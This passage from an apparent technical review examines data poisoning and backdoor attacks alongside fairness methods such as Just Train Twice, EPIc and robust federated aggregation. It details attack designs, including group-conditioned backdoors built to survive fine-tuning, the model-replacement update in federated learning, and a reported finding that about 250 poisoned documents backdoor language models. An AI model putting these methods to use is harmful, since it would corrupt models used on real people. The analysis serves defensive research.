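The second step moves from averages to individual examples. Draw one poisoned example and one clean example from a minority group, and let $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ be the average probabilities for their recorded labels. If the clean example falls above the midpoint of the two averages and the poisoned one below it, the poisoned example has the higher loss. Write $t=(\mu_c-\mu_p)/2$ for the distance from either average to the midpoint, and suppose that both probabilities have standard deviation $\sigma$. Cantelli's inequality, which limits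 how often a variable strays far to one side of its mean, says that each example is on the required side with probability at least $t^2/(t^2+\sigma^2)$. If the two draws are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{poison has the higher loss})\ \ge\ \left(\frac{t^2}{t^2+\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

The proof is correct, but the assumptions are demanding:

- **Flipped labels.** The argument covers poison that differs from clean examples only in its label. It does not cover the targeted attack, which keeps correct labels, or a trigger that the first model has already learned. In that second case, the model would predict the attacker's label and the poison would have a low loss.
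- **Independence.** This is reasonable for separate draws scored by a fixed model. JTT complicates it slightly because it scores the same examples that it used to train the model.
- **Equal variances.** With averages of 0.20 and 0.03, 90% certainty requires a standard deviation of at most 0.02. A model that is confidently right on a fifth of a group and confidently wrong on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.4. The poison's cannot exceed 0.17 if its average is 0.03, so the variances would be unequal. Even if both standard deviations were 0.4, the theorem would guarantee a probability of only 0.2%.

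The conclusion is also narrower than "impossibility" suggests. If poison nearly always has a higher loss than minority examples, a method could ignore the highest losses and upsample the next highest. DORO works this way, but developers would have to know where to put the cut-off. In the experiments, JTT's first model misclassified almost all of the poison and the smallest group, so errors alone could not separate them. EPIc, a defence that removes outliers, also removed many minority images.

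One prediction from the lemma, about the attacker's choice of images, was correct. The CelebA backdoor succeeded 91% to 98% of the time when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues built it from any of the three large groups, but only 0.1% of the time when they built it from blond men. The first model already tends to classify blond men as not blond, so photographs of them with that wrong label are probably easy for it and are not upsampled. An attacker does not have to know this, though. Choosing images from a whole class without regard to groups still gave success rates of 90.7% and 97.3%, presumably because few of the chosen images were of blond men.

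### More weight does not always help the attacker

On Waterbirds, the backdoor worked best with the least upsampling that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried. More upsampling raises the poison's share of the training data, so this result suggests that the attack's strength depends on more than that share. The shares below come from the same calculation as before, and attack success is given with its standard deviation over three runs.

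| Copies of each flagged image | Poison's share of training data | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 66.6% ± 10.0 | 72.3% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 28.8% ± 6.6 | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 20.4% ± 5.9 | 78.0% |
| 150 | 11.2% | 29.4% ± 34.4 | 64.6% |

The share levels off because JTT also multiplies hundreds of wrongly flagged images from the large groups. At these flagging rates, the share could never exceed 12%. That explains why extra copies add little, but not why backdoor success falls by two thirds between 20 and 100 copies. The paper calls the result surprising and does not explain it. Heavy upsampling may teach the model to call some land birds waterbirds even without the white square that acts as the trigger, and those errors would not count as backdoor successes. Average accuracy did fall, from 91.5% with 20 copies to 86.7% with 100.

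The size of the effect also depends on the amount of poison and the network. With 0.4% poison, or about 19 images, the backdoor succeeded 3.5% of the time on Waterbirds. With 2% poison, it succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 points. The larger ResNet-50 was more vulnerable than ResNet-18, with a success rate of 70.6% at 1% poison. Without upsampling, the success rate stayed below 1% in each of these cases, so upsampling made the attack stronger, though its strength is hard to predict.

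### Ordinary label noise

Mislabelled examples can cause the same problem without an attacker, since even a low error rate in the large groups can produce more mislabelled images than there are genuine minority images. On Waterbirds, the predictions of a first model that relies on the background will differ from most of these wrong labels, so the images will be flagged.

Making the first model resistant to label noise does not help. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that such a model predicts the true label of a mislabelled image. The prediction disagrees with the recorded label, so the image goes into the error set. Keeping only the errors with the highest loss makes the problem worse, because those images are the most likely to be mislabelled.

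JTT still beats ordinary training on some datasets but not others. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, compared them on test sets where the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. When 1% of the training images broke the usual pattern and 10% had noisy labels, JTT raised accuracy from 39.2% to 63.2% on handwritten digits with misleading colours, but lowered it from 25.4% to 23.8% on small photographs with misleading image corruptions. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell below that of ordinary training as they added noise. Cleaning the data first did not solve the problem, because the standard noise-removal methods they tested also discarded genuine rare examples.

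AFR is also sensitive to noise. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 88.3% to 58.7% with 10% of labels flipped and to 52.9% with 30%. Ordinary training on the original labels reached 62.6%.

Measuring difficulty without looking at the label can reduce the problem. Ahn and Yun train the first model mainly on easy, typical examples, then give more weight to any examples where its prediction is uncertain. A typical image with a wrong label still gets a confident prediction, so it receives little extra weight. Combined with a loss function designed for noisy labels, this raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 91.8%. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) also found that selecting by uncertainty beat JTT under label noise, though Stromberg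 and colleagues say this method does less well when there is little noise.

The same idea might help against a backdoor made from typical images, if the trigger does not itself make the model uncertain. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues doubt this, arguing that methods based on uncertainty or disagreement between models would also flag poison, because different measures of difficulty tend to pick out the same examples. They did not test those methods, and their argument applies less clearly to a first model trained to ignore unusual examples.

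Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before looking for errors. They replace each label with the majority label among the images most similar to it in the network's representation. This works if the wrong labels are spread at random, but not if they are concentrated in a minority group, because once most labels in a group are wrong, the majority vote reinforces the error. When *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* increased the share of wrong labels in the Waterbirds minority groups from 10% to 60%, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%.

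The same paper proposes comparing training images with a small, correctly labelled set of minority images. An image gets more weight if its representation is close to those of minority images with the same label. A land bird photographed on land but mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight, because it looks unlike the real waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with 30% of all labels flipped, and 78.3% with 60% flipped in the minority groups only. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a clean set with group labels to guide the weights, and its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the other labels flipped.

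Both methods have outside information about rare examples that JTT lacks during training. But random label flips are an easier test than deliberate poisoning. If an attacker made small changes to real minority images, as in the targeted attack on Waterbirds, the poison would resemble the clean reference set and might still receive a high weight.

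## Backdoors and other attacks that exploit group differences

Differences between groups can help an attacker even when nobody has trained the model for fairness. Unequal group sizes can make an ordinary backdoor easier to plant. Other attacks aim to widen the gap between groups or to plant a backdoor that harms only one.

### Unequal classes can strengthen a backdoor

Just Train Twice amplified a backdoor by giving rare-looking images more weight, but Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *RPP* that leaving the data unequal can help the attacker too. They took balanced image datasets and removed images from most of the classes. Their most unequal version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept about 6,000 zeros and about 30 of each other digit, a ratio of 200 to 1. They then put a trigger on some images of the other digits and relabelled those images as zeros.

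With the number of poisoned images fixed at 18, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, and more than 95% of the time on the most unequal data. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of imbalance, because removing clean images also raises the poisoned share, from 0.03% of the full dataset to 0.3% of the roughly 6,300 images that remain.

Lin and colleagues therefore also compared datasets with the same share of poisoned images, 0.3%. They used weak triggers, so most of the attacks succeeded less than half the time. All nine attacks still succeeded more often on the most unequal data than on balanced data, by 6 to 23 percentage points. The success rate rose from 13.8% to 21.8% for a simple patch, and from 30.2% to 53.3% for a trigger that differs from image to image. These increases occurred even though the unequal dataset contained only about a tenth as many poisoned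 images.

This is probably because a model trained on unequal data tends to predict the largest class, so a trigger doesn't have to change the model's output as much when the attacker is targeting that class. Some of the increase may not come from the trigger, though. A model trained on 30 examples of a digit will probably mistake it for a zero more often even without the trigger, and these mistakes count as successful attacks unless the measure excludes them.

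When the trigger was strong, imbalance had no visible effect on the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, a patch trigger with a 0.3% poisoning rate succeeded almost 100% of the time on both balanced and unequal data. But imbalance did make the backdoor harder to disrupt. When the researchers added random noise to the test images, the success rate fell to 77.4% for the balanced data but only to 97.5% for the most unequal data.

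Logit adjustment, a training method that corrects a model's preference for common classes, lowered the backdoor's success from 99.7% to 94.3% at the highest imbalance, which still leaves a serious backdoor. It helped slightly because the poison carried the label of the largest class, whereas Just Train Twice gave extra weight to poison that resembled a small group. Neither equal nor unequal treatment is safe against an attacker who can choose where to place the poison.

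These experiments concern output classes, not protected groups. Lin and colleagues did not test datasets with equal classes but very few people from one group.

Imbalance also makes poison harder to find. Activation clustering, which looks for poison by grouping a network's internal signals, caught 97.8% of patch-poisoned images on balanced CIFAR-10 and none at a ratio of 200. Lin and colleagues propose a detector that examines each image separately. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x$ and measures the largest change in any of the predicted class probabilities $p$:

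$$\Delta P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|p(x)-p(x+\epsilon)\big\|_\infty$$

A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so the detector flags images whose predictions change less than a threshold, set so that about 5% of a sample of clean images would fall below it. On balanced data, it caught 98.5% of the same kind of poison and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean images. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it caught 83.3% of the poison and wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean images.

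With the 100 clean images used here, the paper's theorem limits the expected false alarm rate to about 6%, below the observed 14.3%. The gap may arise because the theorem assumes that the model treats the inspected images and the clean reference images alike, but the model has trained on the inspected images and probably predicts them more steadily. Lin and colleagues also warn that an unrepresentative reference set could spread false alarms unevenly, especially for under-represented groups.

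### Number of poisoned examples or share of the data

Whether an attack's strength depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share also matters for language models. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

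A low percentage of poisoned data does not make a large dataset safe. Collecting more data makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison 1% of the dataset, but not if 250 documents are enough at any size. In that case, even a filter that removes all but 0.01% of the poison may leave too much.

This is consistent with the theorems on malicious noise, in which the harm grows with the corrupted fraction α. Those theorems are about accuracy and fairness on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor can leave both almost unchanged because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. Adding more clean text does little to dilute the backdoor, because clean text contains no examples of the trigger followed by a normal answer.

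An attack on a minority group that uses no trigger differs from a backdoor because clean examples from the group contradict the poisoned ones. If the group grows with the dataset, the attacker may well need more poisoned examples. The experiments on language models did not compare groups, so they do not show that 250 documents would be enough to bias a model against one. They do suggest comparing the number of poisoned examples with the number of clean examples that contradict them, rather than with the size of the whole dataset.

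### Poisoning that aims at unfairness

An attacker may want a model that treats one group badly while its overall accuracy looks normal. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed an early attack of this kind on ordinary models. It searches for training records that make the trained model refuse more people in a disadvantaged group and approve more in an advantaged one. They measure its success by dividing the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the advantaged group's. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

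The loan example from the first section shows how an attack can make a model less fair without changing its accuracy. The bank approves 48 of 60 good borrowers in group 0 and 7 of 10 in group 1. Suppose poisoning makes it approve three more good borrowers in group 0 and refuse three more in group 1. It still makes 93 correct decisions out of 120, but the true-positive rates are now 85% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, so the equal-opportunity gap has grown from 10 points to 45. The ratio of approval rates has fallen from 0.98 to 0.68.

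Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, and report that it created disparities without large effects on overall accuracy. It also worked when the attacker could not see the model or its training data and had to develop the attack on a substitute model trained on similar data.

Mehrabi and colleagues followed in 2021 with attacks that take records from each group, flip their labels and add many copies to the training data. The Proportional Fairness Attack, which *Adversarial Bias* introduced in 2025, adds records that pair the advantaged group with favourable labels and the disadvantaged group with unfavourable ones. It picks people for whom a stand-in model currently predicts the opposite label. The paper proves that enough of these records make naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, predict from group membership alone.

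The table shows results on COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute and equal numbers of poisoned and clean records. The figures are percentage-point changes from the clean model, and the gap is for equalised odds. The earlier attack is the version by Mehrabi and colleagues that picks people at random, with the final poison selected for unfairness.

| Model | Accuracy, 2025 attack | Gap, 2025 attack | Accuracy, earlier attack | Gap, earlier attack |
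|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 | +77.5 | −6.5 | +37.3 |
| Logistic regression | −28.1 | +77.0 | −13.4 | +66.5 |
| Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 | +15.9 | −5.5 | +5.3 |

The newer attack creates larger gaps, but at this level of poisoning it also lowers accuracy, by between 4 and 42 points across the paper's three datasets. Some of this loss is unavoidable. In this version of COMPAS, 65% of the advantaged group and 53% of the disadvantaged group have the favourable outcome, so a model that decides by gender alone is right about only 51% of people. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy would notice, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a smaller gap.

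### Making an unfair model look fair

These attacks change what an ordinary model learns, but an attack on a fair learner can succeed by changing only how unfair a model appears. Jo and colleagues tested an attack that alters the recorded protected attribute of some people and leaves their features and labels alone. This would not affect an ordinary model that does not use the attribute, but a learner trained for equal opportunity needs the attribute to measure the gap in true positive rates between groups.

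In the loan example, suppose the attacker changes one record, moving a good borrower whom the bank refuses from group 1 to group 0. The bank now appears to approve 48 of 61 good borrowers in group 0 and 7 of 9 in group 1, or 79% and 78%. Changing one record out of 120 has reduced the apparent gap from 10 points to 1, so the fair learner makes almost no correction.

Jo and colleagues worked out the smallest share of the data that an attacker must alter to make a fair learner choose the same model as ordinary training. If only one model has the lowest error, the share is

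$$\frac{\Delta\cdot m}{\max\{\text{TPR},\ 1-\text{TPR}\}}$$

Here TPR is the model's true-positive rate over everyone, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between that rate and any group's rate. Good borrowers from each group make up a share of all the data, and $m$ is the smaller of the two shares. In the loan example the formula gives 0.086 × 0.083 / 0.786, or about 0.9%, which is roughly one record. An attacker who can also flip labels needs at least as many. A small group reduces the number of records the attacker must tamper with, as in the theorems on malicious noise, while a large gap increases it because the attacker has more to hide.

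The formula assumes that the learner enforces perfect fairness and can find the best model exactly. In experiments on synthetic data, Jo and colleagues altered 3.2% of the records and made the output of fair learners significantly unfair. Two of the three learners they attacked were designed to cope with corrupted data. One was the method of Celis and colleagues, and the other used a clean validation set.

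The attack tries only to cancel the fairness constraint, so the resulting model should be about as unfair as one trained without the constraint. Its accuracy may even rise, because the constraint had been lowering it. Measuring the gap between groups on data with trustworthy group labels would still reveal the attack.

The 3.2% figure cannot be compared directly with the results of *Adversarial Bias*, which attacked ordinary learners with as much poison as clean data. The two papers used different data and pursued different goals, and neither ran the same attack on both fair and ordinary learners. Chang and colleagues did, so their experiments are better evidence on whether fair learners are much easier to corrupt.

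### Backdoors that act on one group

A group-conditioned backdoor has a trigger that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for one group, while the model still answers correctly for the other. TrojFair did this in image classifiers and BadFair in text models. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) extended the idea to models that process images and text together.

Their attacker has more power than one who only poisons data. This attacker trains a model, publishes it, and waits for others to download it and train it further on their own tasks. Further training usually weakens a backdoor by gradually erasing the learned association. Luo and Shu made their backdoor last longer in two ways. They trained the model's internal representations so that the trigger moves inputs from the targeted group into a separate cluster and leaves those from the other group in place. They also simulated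 later updates and adjusted the trigger to survive them.

One test used photographs of skin lesions. The trigger, a faint pattern across the image plus added text, was meant to make the model diagnose melanoma in women but not in men. The table compares the attack with adapted versions of TrojFair and BadFair on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA. The updates used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Each figure is the difference in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points.

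| Attack | With trigger, at release | With trigger, after two updates | Clean images, after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49.2 | 30.9 | 0.6 |
| TrojFair | 64.3 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| BadFair | 55.7 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

After the updates, the new attack left accuracy on triggered images at 62.3% for women and 93.2% for men, a gap of 30.9 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images was about 96% for both. These percentages are consistent with a final test set of only 77 images from women and 133 from men. With so few images, the differences between the clean gaps are not meaningful, but the difference between 30.9 and 8.8 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

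Such a backdoor barely affects average accuracy because test sets rarely contain the trigger. Even if 1% of the images contained it, split evenly between women and men, average accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 points. Reporting results by sex barely helps, since women's accuracy would fall by about 0.3 points. The usual advice to monitor fairness as well as accuracy works against poisoning that makes a model unfair all the time, but a group-conditioned backdoor can pass both checks.

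The attack was imperfectly concealed. At release, the model's accuracy on clean images was 8.4 points higher for women than for men. An auditor might have noticed this gap, but it would have suggested that the model disadvantaged men, when the attacker meant to harm women. On chest X-rays, where overall accuracy was much lower, the accuracy gap on clean images was still 5.2 points after two updates.

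Methods that help a model remember earlier tasks may also preserve the backdoor. Luo and Shu report a triggered gap of 71.3 points with experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, and 58 to 69 points with the other update methods. However, their main results give about 30 points for what appears to be the same model and data, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is uncertain. In a separate test, removing 30% of the network's neurons, a standard defence, reduced the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points.

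### Group differences that are already in the model

Some attacks don't require poisoning the training data. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, attacked a deployed filter for sexual content using only its ordinary inputs and outputs. They searched for changes to face images that made the filter's scores differ between demographic groups. They could then use the scores to tell which group a person belonged to, even though the filter wasn't trained to do this.

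This attack exploits differences in how a model responds to different groups, so a model that responds more equally might be harder to misuse. Equal performance on normal photographs would not ensure this, because the attacker searches for altered images that an ordinary fairness test does not include.

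## Defences against poisoning that discard minority data

The most direct defence against poisoning is to delete the poisoned examples. A defender who does not know what the attack looks like has to look for examples that seem out of place, and a minority group's examples often do. Filtering out such examples can stop the attack, but it may leave the minority with less influence than in ordinary training. Just Train Twice gives them more weight instead, which can help an attacker.

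### How EPIc works

EPIc (short for effective poison identification) is a filter that runs during training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) introduced it in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, mainly to stop targeted attacks that make small changes to correctly labelled images.

The method relies on gradients, which describe how an example's loss responds to a change in the model's parameters, and so how the example affects the model during training. To make the model misclassify a chosen test image, the poisoned images must together imitate the gradient that the test image would have under the attacker's label. Few images can do this after only a small change. When Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, about 8% of these were enough for the attack to succeed, and the attack failed when only the rest were used. Each effective image starts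 from a different original, and its gradient approaches the test image's gradient in a different way, so early in training it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisoned images.

EPIc looks for this isolation. After a warm-up period, it repeats three steps every few epochs, separately for each class:

1. Choose $k$ medoids, which are examples that represent the others well.
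2. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
3. Delete each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $V$ is the set of examples in the class, the best set of medoids $S$ solves

$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\ |S|=k}\ \sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|$$

An exact solution would take too long to compute, so EPIc adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most.

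Suppose gradients were single numbers and a class had eight examples, at 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 4 and 7. The best three medoids are 4, 7 and one of the low values. The examples at 4 and 7 represent only themselves, so EPIc deletes them. If there were another example at 4.1, it would share a medoid with the one at 4, and EPIc would keep both. Rare examples are safe if they resemble each other closely enough. But in the original eight, the example at 4 could be poison and the one at 7 a genuine photograph of a waterbird on land, and EPIc would delete both.

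On CIFAR-10, EPIc cut the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 45% to 2.3% when medoids made up 10% of the data, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. With 30% medoids, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time and accuracy was 87.1%. Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear which images account for the drop. They also prove that the training loss stays close to what training on all the data would give, provided the deletions barely change the overall gradient. This guarantee does little to protect a minority, because a group with 1% of the data usually contributes only a small part of that gradient.

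### Gradients and loss with two classes

Yang and colleagues report that deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean data and missed much of the effective poison. Gradients might therefore separate poison from hard minority examples where loss cannot.

With only two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, that hope is hard to sustain. To save computation, EPIc compares gradients only at the input to the network's last layer. If the model gives an example's recorded label the probability $\hat p$, and $w_{\text{label}}$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes, the gradient there is

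$$(1-\hat p)\,(w_{\text{other}}-w_{\text{label}})$$

Within a class, only $\hat p$ varies, so the examples lie along a line, as in the invented example above, and each one's position depends only on its loss. Easy examples cluster near $\hat p=1$, while hard ones are scattered along the rest of the line and are more likely to be isolated. With ten classes, the gradient also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong classes, so it carries more information than the loss.

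The published algorithm may also make things worse for small groups because it picks the same number of medoids in every class. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size. If medoids made up 10% of Waterbirds, there would be about 240 in each class, or 22% of the waterbirds and 7% of the land birds. Fewer examples would share each waterbird medoid, so waterbirds, which include the smallest group, would face a higher risk of deletion.

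### What EPIc deleted

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc on poisoned versions of Waterbirds and of a random 10% sample of CelebA. EPIc eventually deleted almost all the poisoned examples, but it deleted the smallest group at nearly the same rate. It deleted a smaller share of the land birds on water, and a far smaller share of the large groups.

To isolate the harm, they compared EPIc with a version that could not delete minority examples and one that deleted them as early as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with overall accuracy in brackets.

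| Data and attack | Minority protected | EPIc as designed | Minority deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 (95.5) | 55.8 (95.0) | 50.7 (94.3) |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 (94.6) | 55.3 (94.2) | 48.1 (93.9) |
| Waterbirds, targeted | 50.2 (95.8) | 43.5 (94.6) | 44.3 (94.6) |
| CelebA sample, backdoor | 54.8 (93.9) | 40.5 (94.0) | 34.8 (93.7) |

The effect is clearest on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower when EPIc could delete minority examples, while overall accuracy was 0.1 points higher. Anyone who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the harm to the worst group. The differences on Waterbirds are smaller than or close to the variation between runs.

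The harm also shrank as the amount of CelebA data grew:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority protected | EPIc as designed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 | 40.5 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3 | 43.1 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 46.4 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9 | 43.6 | 2.3 |

A larger dataset contains more blond men, so each is more likely to have a close neighbour that prevents his deletion. That would explain a rise in the third column, but the gap narrows mostly because the second column falls, which is harder to explain. On the full dataset, the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Ordinary training scored between 41% and 47% on full CelebA in the same paper, under a different attack, so EPIc may have done little harm there compared with no defence. The 14-point figure shows the risk with small datasets more than the typical effect.

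When EPIc spared every minority example, backdoors still succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but the researchers knew which images they had poisoned. A defender who had only group labels could not safely exempt the small groups in Waterbirds. The backdoor there consists of land birds on land labelled "waterbird", so exempting the group of waterbirds on land would also exempt the poison.

Other defences have side effects similar to EPIc's. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested how well several defences resist poisoning and whether they harm some parts of the population more than others. Many of the defences made models more robust but less fair, and the researchers recommend measuring both robustness and fairness when evaluating a defence.

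STRIP, a defence from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use and doesn't alter the training data. It changes each input in several ways and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model's confidence is low. Low entropy suggests a backdoor, for the same reason that steady predictions do in the detector of Lin and colleagues. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues applied STRIP to a Waterbirds model trained with Just Train Twice and found no threshold that caught triggered images without also flagging clean ones. They suspect that the strong regularisation used for group robustness lowers the model's confidence on all inputs. The backdoor's weakness may also have contributed, since the trigger changed only about a fifth of this model's correct predictions. Most triggered images may therefore have had no fixed prediction for STRIP to detect.

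### Filtering first and upsampling afterwards

If upsampling helps poison and filtering removes it, a developer might combine the two. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used EPIc to list suspected poison in Waterbirds, then ran Just Train Twice without upsampling anything on that list. Stopping EPIc later produces a longer list that includes more of the poison and more of the minority. The last row shows a perfect filter that lists only the poison.

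| EPIc stopped after | Worst-group accuracy | Backdoor success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Perfect filter | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Reducing the attack's success rate to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 36 points, to 42.3%. EPIc reached 55.8% without any upsampling. Just Train Twice was still upsampling the images it had wrongly flagged in the large groups, but much of the smallest group no longer had extra weight.

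Stopping after 5 epochs cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 5 points, a trade-off some developers would accept. But reducing the success rate from 6.7% to 0.9% lowered worst-group accuracy by another 31 points. Developers would also have trouble choosing when to stop, because measuring the attack's success requires knowing the trigger.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025) review such pairings in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* and hold that combining two defences should not make either much less effective. None of the three stopping times meets that standard. The perfect filter does, so the two goals are compatible on this dataset if the defender can distinguish poisoned data from minority data.

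### Unusual clients in federated learning

In federated learning, several clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into the next model. The server never sees the training examples, so it cannot filter them and can only look for suspicious updates.

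The standard rule, federated averaging, takes a mean weighted by the size of each client's dataset. One attacker who sends a large enough update can move that mean anywhere. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each model parameter, the server uses the median of the clients' values.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server discards the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest.
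- **Sparsified aggregation.** The server changes only the parameters with the largest combined updates. SparseFed is one such method.

Suppose nine clients send updates that would raise a parameter by 0.1, and a tenth sends one that would raise it by 2.0. The mean is 0.29, but the median is 0.1, and so is the mean after the server discards the two highest and two lowest values. Either rule removes the tenth client's influence. That client may be an attacker or the only hospital that treats a particular group of patients. Sparsified aggregation can have a similar effect, because the combined update to a parameter that matters to one client may be too small to be kept.

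Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated federated training with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. In the uneven split, only 10% of clients had any minority examples. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with federated averaging, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Rule | Split between clients | Loss on worst group | Loss overall |
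|---|---|---|---|
| Median | even | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | even | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed | even | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed with momentum | even | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed with momentum | uneven | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median shows the conflict most clearly, with a loss of almost 24 points on the worst group and none overall. SparseFed's results varied too much between runs to rank its two splits. These figures cover only the losses caused by the defences, because the experiment did not report how many attacks they stopped.

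Minorities lost so much even when the data was evenly split because an even split of a rare group still leaves some clients without it. If 100 clients shared the 56 waterbirds on land, at least 44 would have none. When fewer than half the clients in a round send updates that move a parameter in the direction the minority needs, the median can exclude those updates, however large they are.

### The dilemma for federated learning

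*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify rare but natural inputs. The attacker's update can therefore look like one from an honest client with unusual data, and a server that rejects such updates may also reject the honest client.

To get around this, Li and colleagues proposed in *Ditto* (2021) that each client keep a personal model, trained on the client's own data with a penalty that holds it close to the shared model. The server can then protect the shared model with a strict rule, and an unusual client can recover some of what that model lost. This helps a client with many minority examples more than it helps a person from a minority group whose hospital has few similar patients. Rance and Svoboda also point out in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) that personal models do not solve the problem when everyone has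 to use the same model.

Rance and Svoboda present the conflict as a dilemma, because an attacker can make the shared model unfair when there is no robust aggregation rule, but such a rule may itself make the model unfair by discarding unusual clients.

They support the first half with a new attack. The attacker trains a model $x$ that is accurate for one part of the population and inaccurate for another, and also trains an honest model $w$ to predict what the other clients will send. If there are $K$ clients with equal amounts of data, the attacker submits

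$$Kx-(K-1)w$$

The other $K-1$ clients send models close to $w$, which cancel the second term, so the average is close to $x$. The attacker needs no access to the other clients' updates.

The table shows accuracy under attack and the increase in the accuracy gap between the two parts of the population, in percentage points. The Krum rule discards models far from their nearest neighbours. The census data is the Adult dataset, where the attack targeted women. On CIFAR-10, the attack favoured two of the ten classes.

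| Defence | Census accuracy | Census gap | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | +53.4 | 17.9% | +85.2 |
| Krum | 84.6% | −1.7 | 63.8% | +6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.8% | +1.8 | 63.1% | +6.3 |

On the census data, the attack opened a gap of more than 50 points while lowering overall accuracy by only about 3. Both defences stopped it. On CIFAR-10 they prevented most of the unfairness, but accuracy still fell by almost 30 points.

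Rance and Svoboda built a small task in which a model learns the logical function OR, which returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. Only one of the six honest clients had examples of a particular input pair, and Krum and trimmed mean both treated that client as malicious. Accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy for the other five stayed at 100%. Fair aggregation rules that give unusual clients more weight could not have fixed this, because the lost information never reached the shared model.

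The example also shows why better detection cannot solve the problem completely. If the correct answer for that input pair were 0 instead of 1, a client that sent the same model would do harm. A server that sees only models, and has no outside knowledge of the correct answer, cannot accept the model when the answer is 1 and reject it when the answer is 0.

This proves that no such defence can work for every task, but not that the harm is usually large. On the census data without an attack, Krum widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data by only 0.5 points and trimmed mean by 2.0, which is small compared with the 53-point effect of an attack. Rance and Svoboda accept that some tasks allow a good compromise, but worry that nobody can easily predict which ones. The results of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues lend some support to this concern, since trimmed mean lowered worst-group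 accuracy by almost 46 points in their simulation.

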